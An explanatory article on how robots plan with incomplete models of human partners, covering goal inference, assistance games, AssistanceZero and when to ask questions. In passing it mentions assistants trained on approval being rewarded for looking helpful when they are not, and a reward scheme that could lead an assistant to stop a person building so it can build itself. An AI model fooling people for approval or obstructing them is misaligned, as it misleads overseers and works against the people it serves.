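# Planning with an incomplete model of a human partner: human-robot teaming and AI oversight compared

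## What can a robot fail to know about its human partner?

Human-aware planning is a branch of artificial intelligence that studies machines that take people into account when choosing their actions. An ordinary planner starts from a description of the world and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. When a person works on the same task in the same room, the description also has to cover that person's goals, beliefs and abilities. The robot can't observe these directly, so it has to infer them from what the person does, such as reaching for a cupboard.

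Suppose a robot is helping a person lay the table for dinner. The plates used to be next to the glasses in a cupboard, but someone moved them to the sideboard earlier in the day. A heavy pot of soup is on the stove. The robot does not know whether the person wants plates or glasses next, whether they saw the plates being moved, or whether they can lift the pot. It also does not know what the person expects it to do, such as fetch things, carry the pot, or keep out of the way.

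A robot may not know its human *partner's* goal, beliefs, capabilities or expectations of the robot. The partner's *goal* is what they are trying to bring about, including preferences over ways of doing it, such as setting out plates before glasses. Their *belief* is what they take to be true, and it may be false. For example, a partner who didn't see the plates being moved out of the cupboard will still look for them there. *Capability* is what they are able to do, which may differ from what they choose to do. A partner who leaves the pot on the stove may be too weak to lift it, or may just want the soup to stay hot. The *expected robot model* is the partner's idea of the robot's abilities, its goal and what it will do. If they expect the robot to bring the pot and it fetches the napkins, they will be puzzled, even if napkins were a good choice.

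Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues (2017), in *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming*, drew up much the same list and argued that teaming is mostly a problem of cognition rather than physical coordination. They distinguished a "proactive" agent, which models its teammates' goals, capabilities, preferences and knowledge, from a "social" agent, which also models what the teammates expect of it. In their search-and-rescue example, a robot moves a heavy object out of a doorway because it has a model of what its human teammate can lift. Later the human finds a victim and needs a medical kit, but doesn't know where one is. The robot is busy elsewhere, so it leaves its own kit in the hallway where it expects the human to pass, and tells them it is there.

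The scenario is a thought experiment and not evidence about real robots, but it shows why a robot has to combine these kinds of knowledge. The robot needed to know the human's goal (treat the victim) and what the human did not know (where to find a kit), and to predict the human's route. It could not observe any of these directly, so it had to infer or learn them. The result will usually be an *incomplete model*, which leaves some facts about the person open.

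### Planning models and hidden states

A planning model is a formal description of a task that a program can search. In the version that Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, use, it has five parts: a set of facts that can be true or false, a set of actions, a starting state, a goal, and a cost for each action. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can take it, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. For "put the plates on the table", the precondition is that the robot is holding the plates. The action adds the fact "plates on table" and deletes the fact "robot holding plates". In symbols, an action $a$ turns state $s$ into

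$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{dels}(a)) \cup \mathrm{adds}(a)$$

The goal specifies only the facts that matter. Here, the plates and glasses must be on the table, but the napkins can be anywhere. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if it ends in a state that satisfies the goal, and optimal if no valid plan has a lower cost.

All this takes the current state as known. When part of the state is hidden, planners often turn to a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set out the standard form. There are states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a probability $T(s, a, s')$ that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. In addition there are observations, with a probability $O(s', a, o)$ of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to $s'$.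 The robot never reads off the state. It holds a probability $b(s)$ for each one and revises it after every step:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s', a, o)\sum_{s} T(s, a, s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

The formula adds up the probabilities of all the ways the robot could have ended in $s'$, weights the total by how well $s'$ fits what the robot observed, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Researchers call the result the robot's "belief state", but *posterior* is less likely to confuse readers when people have beliefs as well.

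In a small example from Kaelbling and colleagues, a robot stands in a row of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three are blank and look identical. Each move goes in the intended direction 90% of the time and in the opposite direction otherwise, and a robot that runs into the end of the row stays where it is. The robot starts by giving each blank square a probability of one third. After it moves east and does not see the goal, the probabilities become 10% for the first square, 45% for the second and 45% for the fourth. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probability of the fourth square rises to about 74%, so the robot has a good idea of where it is even though it has seen only blank squares.

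With a human partner, the hidden part of the state can include the partner's goal, belief and capabilities. A POMDP treats actions that change the world and actions that gather information in the same way, which suits this setting because most actions do both. For example, carrying the plates over lays part of the table and also reveals whether the partner takes them or waves them away. Kaelbling and colleagues list the need to enumerate every state as a weakness of their methods. Each yes-or-no question about the partner doubles the number of states, so four such questions multiply it by sixteen.

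### Whose model of whom

Describing two parties' models of themselves and of each other soon becomes clumsy in ordinary language, so the field uses a notation. *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022) gives the fullest version. The superscript indicates whom the model describes, and the subscript indicates who holds it. When the two are the same, the subscript is omitted.

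| Symbol | Who holds it | What it describes | At the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M^R$ | Robot | The robot itself | It can carry the pot |
| $M^H$ | Partner | The partner themselves | They want plates and take them to be in the cupboard |
| $M^H_r$ | Robot | The partner | The partner probably wants plates |
| $M^R_h$ | Partner | The robot | It will bring the pot |
| $M^*_r$ | Robot | The whole task | The plates are on the sideboard |
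| $M^*_h$ | Partner | The whole task | The plates are in the cupboard |

Neither party knows the true task, $M^*$, which underlies these six. The third row is the *partner model*, and the fourth is the expected robot model. The robot cannot observe the partner's mind directly, so it has only an estimate of $M^R_h$. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (Kambhampati, 2019) marks this estimate with a tilde, $\tilde{M}^R_h$. Many papers omit the tilde because the robot only ever has the estimate to work with.

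$M^R$ and $M^H$ are meant to be models that the robot and the human, respectively, can carry out. $M^H_r$ and $M^R_h$ are what Sreedharan and colleagues call models of expectation, and they may not be possible to carry out. For example, if a robot's $M^H_r$ includes a partner strong enough to lift a pot, the robot may build a joint plan that fails because the real partner can't lift it.

Separate task models let the robot distinguish the partner's view of their own abilities from its own view of them, which a single partner model would not separate. Suppose the partner thinks they can lift the pot and the robot has good grounds to think they can't. The robot needs the partner's view in $M^H_r$ to predict that they will try, and its own view in $M^*_r$ to predict that they will fail. According to Zahedi and colleagues, most research treats the two views as the same. They add that most work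 attributes disagreement between person and machine to a difference in knowledge, although two parties with the same facts can still reach different conclusions if one of them reasons less far ahead.

The models serve two broad purposes in their framework. In *model-following* behaviour an agent takes the other party's model into account in its own choices, as when the robot brings the pot because the partner expects it. In *model-communication* behaviour an agent tries to change what the other party's model contains, by telling them or by acting so that they notice. (Explaining a surprising plan by correcting the partner's model of the robot goes by the name of model reconciliation.)

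### Incomplete is not the same as wrong

An incomplete model of the partner includes the true answer among several possibilities but doesn't identify which one it is. For example, the robot may be unsure whether its partner wants plates or glasses, when the partner wants glasses. A wrong model leaves out the true answer, as when the robot considers only plates and glasses but the partner is looking for candles.

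Evidence can repair only the first kind of ignorance, because probabilistic updating shifts weight among the options on the robot's list and can't give any to an option that is missing. Since the probabilities always sum to one, the robot may grow confident in whichever listed option best fits the search for candles, even if the fit is poor. POMDPs don't solve this problem. They allow for uncertainty about which state holds but assume that the list of states is right, since Kaelbling and colleagues define the planning problem as starting from a "complete and correct model" of how the world behaves.

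Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, call an error in the robot's model of the person an "unknown unknown", because the robot is unaware of it. They suggest that the robot can detect such an error when it explains its plan in terms that should satisfy the person and the person is still not satisfied. The robot can then look for more information. This method helps only after something has gone badly, and only if the person speaks up.

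### Four ways to represent what is open

The simplest representation is a list of candidates with a probability for each. At the table, each candidate combines a goal (the partner wants plates or glasses) with a belief (the partner did or did not see the plates move). That makes four candidates, each starting at 25%. Now the partner opens the old cupboard. Suppose someone who wants plates and saw them go to the sideboard would do that one time in ten, and someone in any of the other three cases would do it nine times in ten. The update leaves about 4% on "wants plates, saw the move" and 32% on each of the others, so the probability of glasses is about 64%. A robot that assumed the partner knew about the move would have arrived at 90% and would be fetching glasses with far too much confidence.

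To infer a person's goal from their actions, a robot has to estimate how likely each action would be under each possible goal, and this is the hard part. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) uses a large language model for this. A person and a robot build a structure that each sees from a different side, and the robot has to infer the person's private target. The language model generates plausible human actions for each candidate target, and the system compares them with what the person has actually done. The robot therefore doesn't have to compute the best course of action separately for every candidate. The survey *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025) describes robots that instead keep probabilities over how far the person has got in a task plan. It identifies linking language models' abstract reasoning to the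 robot's live sensor data as the main difficulty in using them for this role.

A helper with a list of candidate goals can estimate how likely each goal is, what the partner would do next under each, and whether asking is worthwhile, which are the things it most needs to know. The list gives it no information about anything that isn't on it.

When the open questions concern the facts and rules of the task, a more compact option is an annotated model, which is a planning model with some facts marked as possible. An action can have possible preconditions and effects as well as known ones, and the starting state and goal can also include possible facts. With $k$ such marks, the model represents $2^k$ complete models. In one demonstration by Chakraborti and colleagues, a robot is unsure what a human commander believes about four things: two passages in a damaged building, whether the robot can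 use its hands, and whether clearing rubble requires them. The commander's model could therefore be any of sixteen.

Each mark can carry a probability $p$. The probability of one complete version is then the product of $p$ for every possible fact the version includes and $1-p$ for every one it leaves out. If the robot gives 50% to "partner can lift the pot" and 60% to "partner can reach the top shelf", the version in which the partner can do neither has probability 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. This calculation treats the two facts as independent, but frailty would affect both, so 20% is probably too low for a frail partner.

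An annotated model is good for testing plans. A plan in which the robot carries the pot works in every version of the model, while a plan that leaves it to the partner works in versions whose probabilities add up to 50%. The model does not by itself predict which of several workable plans the partner will choose. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge in their 2017 paper that such models are also hard to learn from data.

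A robot can learn a function that estimates how far a plan lies from what people expect, instead of modelling those expectations explicitly. People label examples of robot behaviour, and a learning program fits the function to the labels. Kambhampati describes this as the "model-free" route to behaviour that people find understandable. At the table, the function might rate "pot first, then napkins" above the reverse. But the robot can't learn from the score that the partner expects the pot because they think the soup is ready, so it wouldn't know which belief to correct if the soup isn't ready. The function also has no information about the partner's strength or next move.

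The fourth option is to learn a policy that imitates people by mapping each situation to what a person does in it. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, built one for a driving simulation. A neural network predicted the human driver's next moves from both cars' recent movements, their current state and the robot car's plan, without representing what the driver wants. The robot then planned its driving around the prediction.

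A model that imitates recorded human behavior may be all a robot needs to predict its partner's next move in familiar situations. But the robot's own choices lead to situations that the recordings never covered, and small errors accumulate. With an error rate of $\epsilon$ per step, the total over $T$ steps can grow in proportion to $\epsilon T^2$. In Swamy and colleagues' driving simulation, the network that learned only from recorded data failed to improve even with a lot of it. Another method, which assumed that the driver was pursuing some reward and learned only what that reward was, needed less data. The comparison favored the second method, because the simulated driver was programmed to behave exactly as the method assumed. Still, imitation has a general limit. A policy trained on a hundred dinners can predict that the partner will open the cupboard, but it can't distinguish a partner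 who wants glasses from one who hasn't heard about the plates.

A robot should probably use several of these at once, since each is good at something different, but how to combine them is unsettled. The 2017 paper notes that a person's capabilities, intentions and emotions are closely related even when they are modeled separately, and that nobody yet understands how the models interact.

### The overseer

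An *overseer* is a person who judges, corrects or can stop an AI system's behaviour, and who may take no part in the task. At dinner, this could be a host in another room who watches the table through a camera. The robot finds a cracked plate and leaves it on the sideboard; the host sees five plates for six guests and marks the job down. The crack is *private information*, meaning that one party, here the robot, has observed it and the other has not. The commander in the rescue scenarios of Chakraborti and colleagues is in a similar position, running the operation from outside the building with a map that the disaster has made out of date, while the robot inside can see which passages are blocked. The robot's main problem with a partner is how little it knows about the person. An overseer adds a second problem, because the person may know little about what the system saw and did, and a system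 that learns from the overseer's feedback has to allow for that.

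## How does a robot infer what its partner wants, and help before it is sure?

A partner who wants glasses will mostly walk towards the glasses. Goal inference works backwards from the walking to the goal, using Bayes' rule. The robot multiplies the probability of each candidate goal $g$ by how likely the partner would be to take the observed action $a$ in state $s$ if that were their goal. It then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

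$$P(g \mid s, a) = \frac{P(a \mid s, g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(a \mid s, g')\,P(g')}$$

In the cupboard example, the likelihoods $P(a \mid s, g)$ ("nine times in ten") were assumptions. A working robot needs a rule to calculate them for any action and goal.

A common choice is to treat the partner as *Boltzmann-rational*. Such a person chooses better actions more often than worse ones, with probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value. When the robot counts costs instead of values, the rule is

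$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{-\beta Q_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\beta Q_g(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q_g(s,a)$ is the total cost of reaching goal $g$ if the partner starts with action $a$, and $\beta$ sets how reliable the partner is. When $\beta$ is zero, the partner chooses at random. As $\beta$ grows, the partner comes closer to always choosing the action with the lowest total cost.

Suppose the glasses are three steps to the partner's left, the plates are three steps to the right, and each step has a cost of 1. Reaching the goal takes 3 steps if the partner's first step is toward it, and 5 if the first step is away from it, because the partner has to come back. With $\beta = 1$, a partner who wants glasses steps left with probability $e^{-3}/(e^{-3}+e^{-5})$, or 0.88, and a partner who wants plates does so with probability 0.12. If the robot starts at 0.5 for each goal, one step left raises the probability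 of glasses to 0.88. A second step left is just as informative, because a step away from the goal still adds 2 steps even though the partner is now closer to the glasses. It raises the probability to 0.98.

The robot now has to decide whether to help or wait. Suppose the penalty is 4 for fetching the wrong item and 1 for waiting a turn. The expected penalty for helping is 4 times the chance of error, so helping is better than waiting when that chance is below 0.25. Before the partner moves, the expected penalty for helping is 2, so the robot waits. After the partner takes one step left, the robot is 88% sure that the partner wants the glasses. The expected penalty falls to 0.48, and the robot goes to get them. If the penalty for a mistake were 20, as it might be with a pot of hot soup, the chance of error would have to be below 0.05, and the robot would wait for the partner's second step.

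The robot's inference also depends on $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$, one step left brings the probability of glasses to only 0.73, so the robot waits for another step. If $\beta$ is very high, one absent-minded step can make the robot almost certain of the wrong goal.

### The hidden-goal decision process

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) builds goal inference into planning by using the hidden-goal Markov decision process, a model that Fern and Tadepalli (2010) introduced. A person picks a goal from a finite list and keeps it, then takes turns acting with the assistant. The assistant sees the whole state of the world and everything the person does, but not the goal, and it can always choose to do nothing. The model includes the person's policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state for each goal and need not be a good one.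 This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) in which only the goal is hidden.

Less is hidden here than in a general POMDP, but the problem is not much easier in the worst case. Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a certain outcome. (PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but, as far as anyone knows, not always in a reasonable amount of time.) The proof uses a case in which the person's actions reveal nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. Fern and colleagues call such cases "pathological" and point out that ordinary purposeful behaviour usually reveals the goal early.

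In a restricted version of the problem, simple methods come with a guarantee. Each action the person might take has a matching form of help, such as opening the door they are about to walk through. The person accepts help whenever it suits their goal, and a wrong offer carries no penalty. The assistant tracks which goals still fit everything the person has done, and offers the help most likely to suit the person's actual goal.

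Each refusal then eliminates at least half of the remaining probability. If the offer suited goals with at least half of that probability, the refusal rules those goals out. If it suited goals with less than half, so did the action the person took instead, because the assistant had offered the most widely suitable action, and seeing the person's action rules out the other goals. The number of refused offers is therefore at most $\log_2(1/P(g))$, where $P(g)$ is the initial probability of the true goal. With thirty equally likely dishes, the assistant makes at most four wrong offers before it knows which one the person is cooking. In some environments no assistant can do much better, because Fern and colleagues also constructed a case in which the expected number of refused offers under any policy is at least half of $\log_2$ of the number of goals.

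The guarantee holds only if unneeded help does no harm and the partner never slips, and setting a dinner table may not meet either condition. Opening a door that nobody uses is harmless, but a robot holding a stack of plates can get in the way. A single action that doesn't fit the partner's true goal also removes that goal from the list for good. For the general problem, Fern and colleagues used Bayes' rule with a short-sighted choice of action. They sometimes added a few steps of look-ahead, which improved results slightly but took significantly more computing time. They tested the approach with people in two game-like environments and on folder navigation in a computer desktop, and it substantially reduced users' effort in all three.

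### Helping several goals at once

Many robots wait until one goal is probable enough, then help with it. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, call this "predict-then-act" and showed that it can give little help. In one of their experiments, a person used a joystick to steer a robot arm and pick up one of several bites of food on a plate. The predict-then-act system assisted for only 31% of the time on average, and took 29.4 seconds to reach the confidence it needed to start. The robot could have helped before knowing which bite the person wanted, because every bite required turning the fork the right way and bringing it close to the plate.

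Their alternative picks the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals:

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a} \sum_g P(g)\, Q_g(s,a)$$

Whether one action can serve several goals depends on where the robot is. If its hand is directly between two objects, any move towards one is a move away from the other, so the robot does little until it learns more. If its hand is further back, moving forward helps with both, even when the person is equally likely to want either object.

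A full POMDP solution would also consider what the robot will learn later, but it required too much computation for continuous movement. Javdani and colleagues used *hindsight optimization*, an approximation that *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) had already applied to this problem. The approximation computes each $Q_g$ as if the robot will know the goal from the next step onwards. The calculation is fast because the robot can solve one ordinary planning problem per goal and average the results.

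Because the planner assumes that the robot will learn the goal for free at the next step, the robot also never acts in order to learn. If asking "Glasses or plates?" carried a small penalty, the planner would see no benefit to offset it, so doing nothing would always score at least as well. Javdani and colleagues count this as an advantage for a shared joystick, where a robot that pushed against the user to see how they reacted would be maddening. Never asking works when the person's own actions soon reveal the goal. But if the partner starts by fetching a tray, which would do for glasses or plates, the robot learns nothing about which they want and still won't ask.

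The table example took the same shortcut when it set the cost of waiting at 1, and a planner that overestimates what it is about to learn will wait too long. After one more step from the partner, the robot would still be wrong 12% of the time, which adds 0.48 to the expected cost. The cost of waiting is therefore about 1.48, so the robot should help once its chance of error is below 37%, instead of waiting until it is below 25%.

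In the user studies of grasping objects and picking up food, people reached their goals faster and with less joystick input using the new method than using a leading predict-then-act method. They preferred the new method for picking up food but had no clear preference for grasping. In a third study, a person wrapped gift boxes while a robot stamped other boxes on the same table. With the new method, people spent less time idle and less time in collision with the robot, but the results for total time were mixed because the predict-then-act robot could use a better motion planner once it had settled on a goal. Javdani and colleagues assumed that users don't change their goals or adapt to the robot, but many real users will do both.

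### Combining what people do and what they say

People also talk, usually leaving out whatever the situation makes obvious. In one test problem from Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, a person puts three plates on the table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?". The request doesn't give a number, but the plates do. Their system, CLIPS, uses the person's actions and words as evidence about one underlying plan. It works in four steps:

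1. For each candidate goal, CLIPS makes a plan for both parties together. The plan is a Boltzmann distribution over joint actions, so it covers what the person would do and also what they would expect the robot to do.
2. It works out what a person with each plan might say. It runs the plan a few steps ahead, picks out the notable actions, and turns a few of them into a command such as "robot hands over key 2". A language model then estimates how likely the person's actual sentence would be as a way of putting that command.
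3. It multiplies the probability of each goal and plan by the likelihood of the person's action and the likelihood of their sentence, then rescales.
4. It chooses the robot's action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals and plans, using the same approximation as Javdani and colleagues.

Step 3 leaves out the robot's own behaviour. If the robot has been standing still and assumes the joint plan explains both its own actions and the person's, it will conclude that the person must want something that needs no help. CLIPS avoids this error by treating the robot's past actions as interventions from outside the plan, so they are not evidence about the goal.

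Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems in a grid world where the person wants one of four gems, often behind locked doors, and the robot can fetch keys and open doors. They also tested it on 25 problems in a simulated home, such as laying a table. They compared it with versions that used only language or only actions. On the grid problems, they also tested GPT-4V, a vision-and-language model from 2023, and asked 100 people to judge what the person wanted and how to help. The table shows the average probability that each gave to the true goal, and how much effort the person being helped needed, relative to CLIPS.

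| | True goal, gems | True goal, household | Person's effort, gems | Person's effort, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Language only | 0.55 | 0.37 | 1.18 | 1.35 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 | 1.46 | 1.33 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | – | – | – |
| Human judges | 0.67 | – | – | – |

No method could reach 1.00, because in some problems the evidence fits several goals equally well. CLIPS still often chose good help in those cases. In one, the person asks for a red door to be unlocked, but there are two red doors, and CLIPS opened the one that leads to both gems the person might want. Across the grid problems, its choices of help correlated at 0.96 with the human judges' average.

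The effort figures probably overstate the method's benefit, because the person being helped was simulated by a program that followed a joint plan of the kind CLIPS assumes people have. CLIPS also has to enumerate the possible goals, plans and commands, which was feasible with four gems but won't be in a large problem. The GPT-4V result is weak evidence about current models.

### Goals that change, and goals nobody listed

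All of these methods assume that the partner's goal stays the same and is on the robot's list. Both assumptions fail in ordinary kitchens.

When the goal changes, evidence for the old one gets in the way. If the robot has seen ten actions that favour glasses, each as strong as a step left in the earlier example, it will need ten equally strong ones for plates just to get back to even odds. A simple remedy is to allow for a change at every step. Before each update, the robot moves a little probability from every goal to the others:

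$$P(g_t) = \sum_{g_{t-1}} P(g_t \mid g_{t-1})\,P(g_{t-1})$$

If the robot assumes a 5% chance that its partner switches goals at each step, two actions in favour of plates are enough to raise the probability of plates to 78%. But the robot also forgets evidence that is still good. For example, if someone chops vegetables for a stew and then decides to make a salad, the chopping is still relevant.

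*I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that tries to keep using the relevant part of a person's past actions after they switch recipes. The robot has a bank of recipes, with many ways of carrying out each, and tracks several subsets of the person's past actions that could belong to a single recipe. When no subset fits any recipe any longer, the robot concludes that the person has switched. It then looks for past actions that could belong to a new recipe, dropping the most specialized ones first, since fetching a bowl is more likely to remain useful than adding chocolate. It also favours jobs that many recipes need, leaving the person the steps that reveal what they are making.

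The simulations covered 30 recipes and all 870 ways of starting one and finishing another. The simulated cook either kept to one recipe, switched once without making mistakes, or switched once and made a mistake 10% of the time. When the cook switched, the new method settled on the right recipe sooner than one based on the formula above, and the pair wasted fewer steps. When the cook didn't switch, both methods settled on the recipe about halfway through. In the only trial with a physical robot, one of the researchers switched from a berry smoothie to a fruit parfait by putting yogurt into a glass instead of the blender. The new method detected the switch quickly, while the older one had trouble until the last step. The result depends on the simulated cooks being realistic, and they took strict turns with the robot and never repeated an action.

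*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, presents BALI, a system for inferring goals that nobody has listed in advance. The person states a loose preference, such as "something sweet and healthy", and starts cooking. A language model proposes dishes that fit the preference and the actions so far, scores them, and adds or removes dishes as the person cooks. The robot then searches a few steps ahead for actions that suit the dishes currently on the list. It can also ask a question when it is uncertain enough.

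Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated meals, averaging 22.7 steps, and counted the extra steps that the robot's mistakes caused. Without asking any questions, BALI caused 4.9 extra steps per meal. A small language model that picked the robot's next action caused 13.1, and an earlier method that infers open-ended goals from dialogue alone caused 13.4. BALI's top guess at the dish was right 57.5% of the time, barely more often than theirs (56.4% and 56.7%), but the true dish was among its top three guesses 98% of the time. BALI probably caused fewer extra steps because it planned for several dishes at once, so it could help with the right one before identifying it. When BALI could ask questions, it asked about two per meal, and with a larger language model its top guess was right 79% of the time and it caused 3.1 extra steps.

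The system still works better with a list. When Ghose and colleagues gave it the 30 recipes in advance, with no questions allowed, the extra steps fell from 4.9 to 1.9. The goals in the open-ended test also came from those 30 recipes, though the robot didn't have the list. They were ordinary dishes like pasta and oatmeal, which a language model is likely to think of, so a cook inventing something odd would be a harder test. In its three trials with a physical robot, the system took 12 to 14 seconds per step, which is slow for a kitchen.

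### When the partner knows that the robot is learning

So far the partner has not adapted to the robot. A real partner will notice that the robot is trying to help, and may act differently so that it can. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan described this as a game called *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain a person's observed behaviour. In the cooperative version, that person is also a player and wants the observer to succeed.

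Researchers now usually call this an *assistance game*. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it as follows. A person $\mathbf{H}$ and an assistant $\mathbf{R}$ act in a shared world and receive the same reward, $R(s, a^{\mathbf{H}}, a^{\mathbf{R}}; \theta)$. The reward depends on parameters $\theta$ that stand for the goal, and only the person knows them at the start. Both players try to maximize the expected value of

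$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T$$

where $r_t$ is the shared reward at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The person chooses on the basis of the state and the goal. The assistant has to choose on the basis of the state and everything that has happened so far, because the history is its only evidence about the goal. In this basic form both players see the whole state, and $\theta$ is the only secret.

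If the person's policy is fixed, the game reduces to a POMDP of the kind that Fern and colleagues studied. If it isn't, the person can choose actions partly to teach the robot what they want. Suppose the napkins are straight ahead, and the shortest routes to the glasses on the left and the plates on the right can also begin with a step straight ahead. A partner who ignores the robot may start that way whichever item they want, so the step reveals little. But if the partner wants glasses and knows that the robot is learning, they have a reason to turn left at once, since that route is just as short and lets the robot start helping sooner. If the robot knows that its partner reasons this way, it can infer from a step straight ahead that the partner probably wants napkins, because otherwise they would have turned.

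The robot sees the same step in both cases but should draw different conclusions. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a distinctive feature of assistance games is that the robot's update depends on the person's entire policy, including what they would have done with a different goal, and not just on the action it observed. This makes communication more efficient when the two sides understand each other. But if the robot assumes its partner is teaching when the partner is just walking to the glasses, it will bring napkins by mistake.

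Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the best pair of policies is intractable to compute in general, and that it may assume people reason more strategically than they do. CLIPS avoids the problem by using a fixed model in which the person plans for the team but does not reason about how the robot interprets each move.

Laidlaw and colleagues see another advantage in assistance games. Developers commonly train AI assistants on people's approval of their answers, which can reward an assistant for looking helpful when it isn't. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the person's actual goal, so the assistant gains nothing by fooling them. But it still has to infer that goal from the person's behaviour, and it will do this badly if its model of the person is poor.

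### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in toy worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with about $10^{400}$ possible goals in Minecraft, a computer game about placing and breaking blocks. A person and an assistant build a house together, but only the person has the blueprint. They work in a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions with ten types of block, including air. The pair gains a point for each correct placement or removal and loses a point for each wrong one. The assistant can help with some tasks while knowing little about the goal, such as digging out the foundation once the person has marked its outline, but it needs to know much more to add the decorations.

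They first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error, without planning ahead. It failed because the learning signal was very noisy. The assistant's points depended partly on what the person did, and even a sensible guess about the house was often wrong. Early in training, the clearest lesson was that placing blocks tended to lose points, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing.

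AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding how to act on it. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, using a neural network and a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's network suggests good moves and estimates how well a position will turn out, and AssistanceZero's network also predicts what the person will do next and what the finished house should look like. The search uses these predictions to simulate several moves ahead and estimate the points they would earn. Training adjusts the network's outputs to match the moves the search chose, the points the pair went on to earn, what the person did and the actual blueprint.

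The network predicts the goal house by giving a probability for each type of block at each position, so it can handle an enormous number of possible goals without listing them.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant on 1,000 runs with houses it hadn't seen in training, alongside a program that imitates human players:

| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share built by assistant |
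|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search during the test and used only the network's suggested moves. Its advantage therefore came from better training, not from extra computation at test time. The best PPO variant was rewarded only for the assistant's own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this could encourage an assistant to stop the person from building so that it can do the building itself.

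They also compared ways of simulating the person. Models that tried to maximize reward, including one that approximated Boltzmann rationality, predicted real players' actions badly and built far too fast. They finished at least 96% of a house in five minutes, when real players had finished 42%. Models that only imitated recorded play predicted individual actions well but built too slowly, finishing about 70% in twenty minutes, compared with 95% for people. A model that combined imitation with planning came close to real players in both actions and speed, and the assistants trained with it generally performed best. Boltzmann rationality was therefore a poor description of people building a house, though it may still be good enough for modeling a choice between two cupboards.

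After a practice round, 16 people each built a house in four ways, in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On average, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. Participants were impressed that when it had placed several wrong blocks and they broke one or two, it would remove the others. The group was small, but the study is better evidence than most in this area because real people did the work and the assistant had never seen their houses.

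## When should a robot ask, and when should it act to find out?

Besides helping or waiting, a robot that can speak can ask "Glasses or plates?", which interrupts the partner but settles the matter at once. By the standard test in decision theory, a question is worth asking when its *value of information* outweighs the disadvantages of asking. The value of information is how much an answer would improve the expected outcome of what the robot does next.

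Let $C(a,g)$ be the cost of the robot's action $a$ when the partner's goal is $g$, and let $o$ stand for a possible answer. Then

$$\mathrm{VOI} = \min_a \sum_g P(g)\,C(a,g) \;-\; \sum_o P(o)\,\min_a \sum_g P(g \mid o)\,C(a,g)$$

The first term is the expected cost of the robot's best choice without an answer. The second is the average cost of its best choice after it hears one.

In the earlier example, the penalty was 4 for fetching the wrong item and 1 for waiting a turn. Suppose that asking a question has a penalty of 0.3 and always gets a true answer. Asking then removes all chance of error, so its total penalty is 0.3. Waiting has a penalty of at least 1, so it is never better than asking.

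| Steps the partner has taken to the left | Chance of error | Cost of helping now | Cost of asking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.00 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.07 | 0.30 |

The robot should ask at the start and after one step, but help without asking after two. Asking is worthwhile only while the chance of error is above 0.075, which is the penalty for asking (0.3) divided by the penalty for a mistake (4). If the penalty for a mistake were 20, as with the hot soup, the threshold would be 0.015, and the robot should still ask after the second step.

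An answer has no value yet if it wouldn't change the robot's next move. If the plates and the glasses were both on the sideboard, the robot could go there first and then ask.

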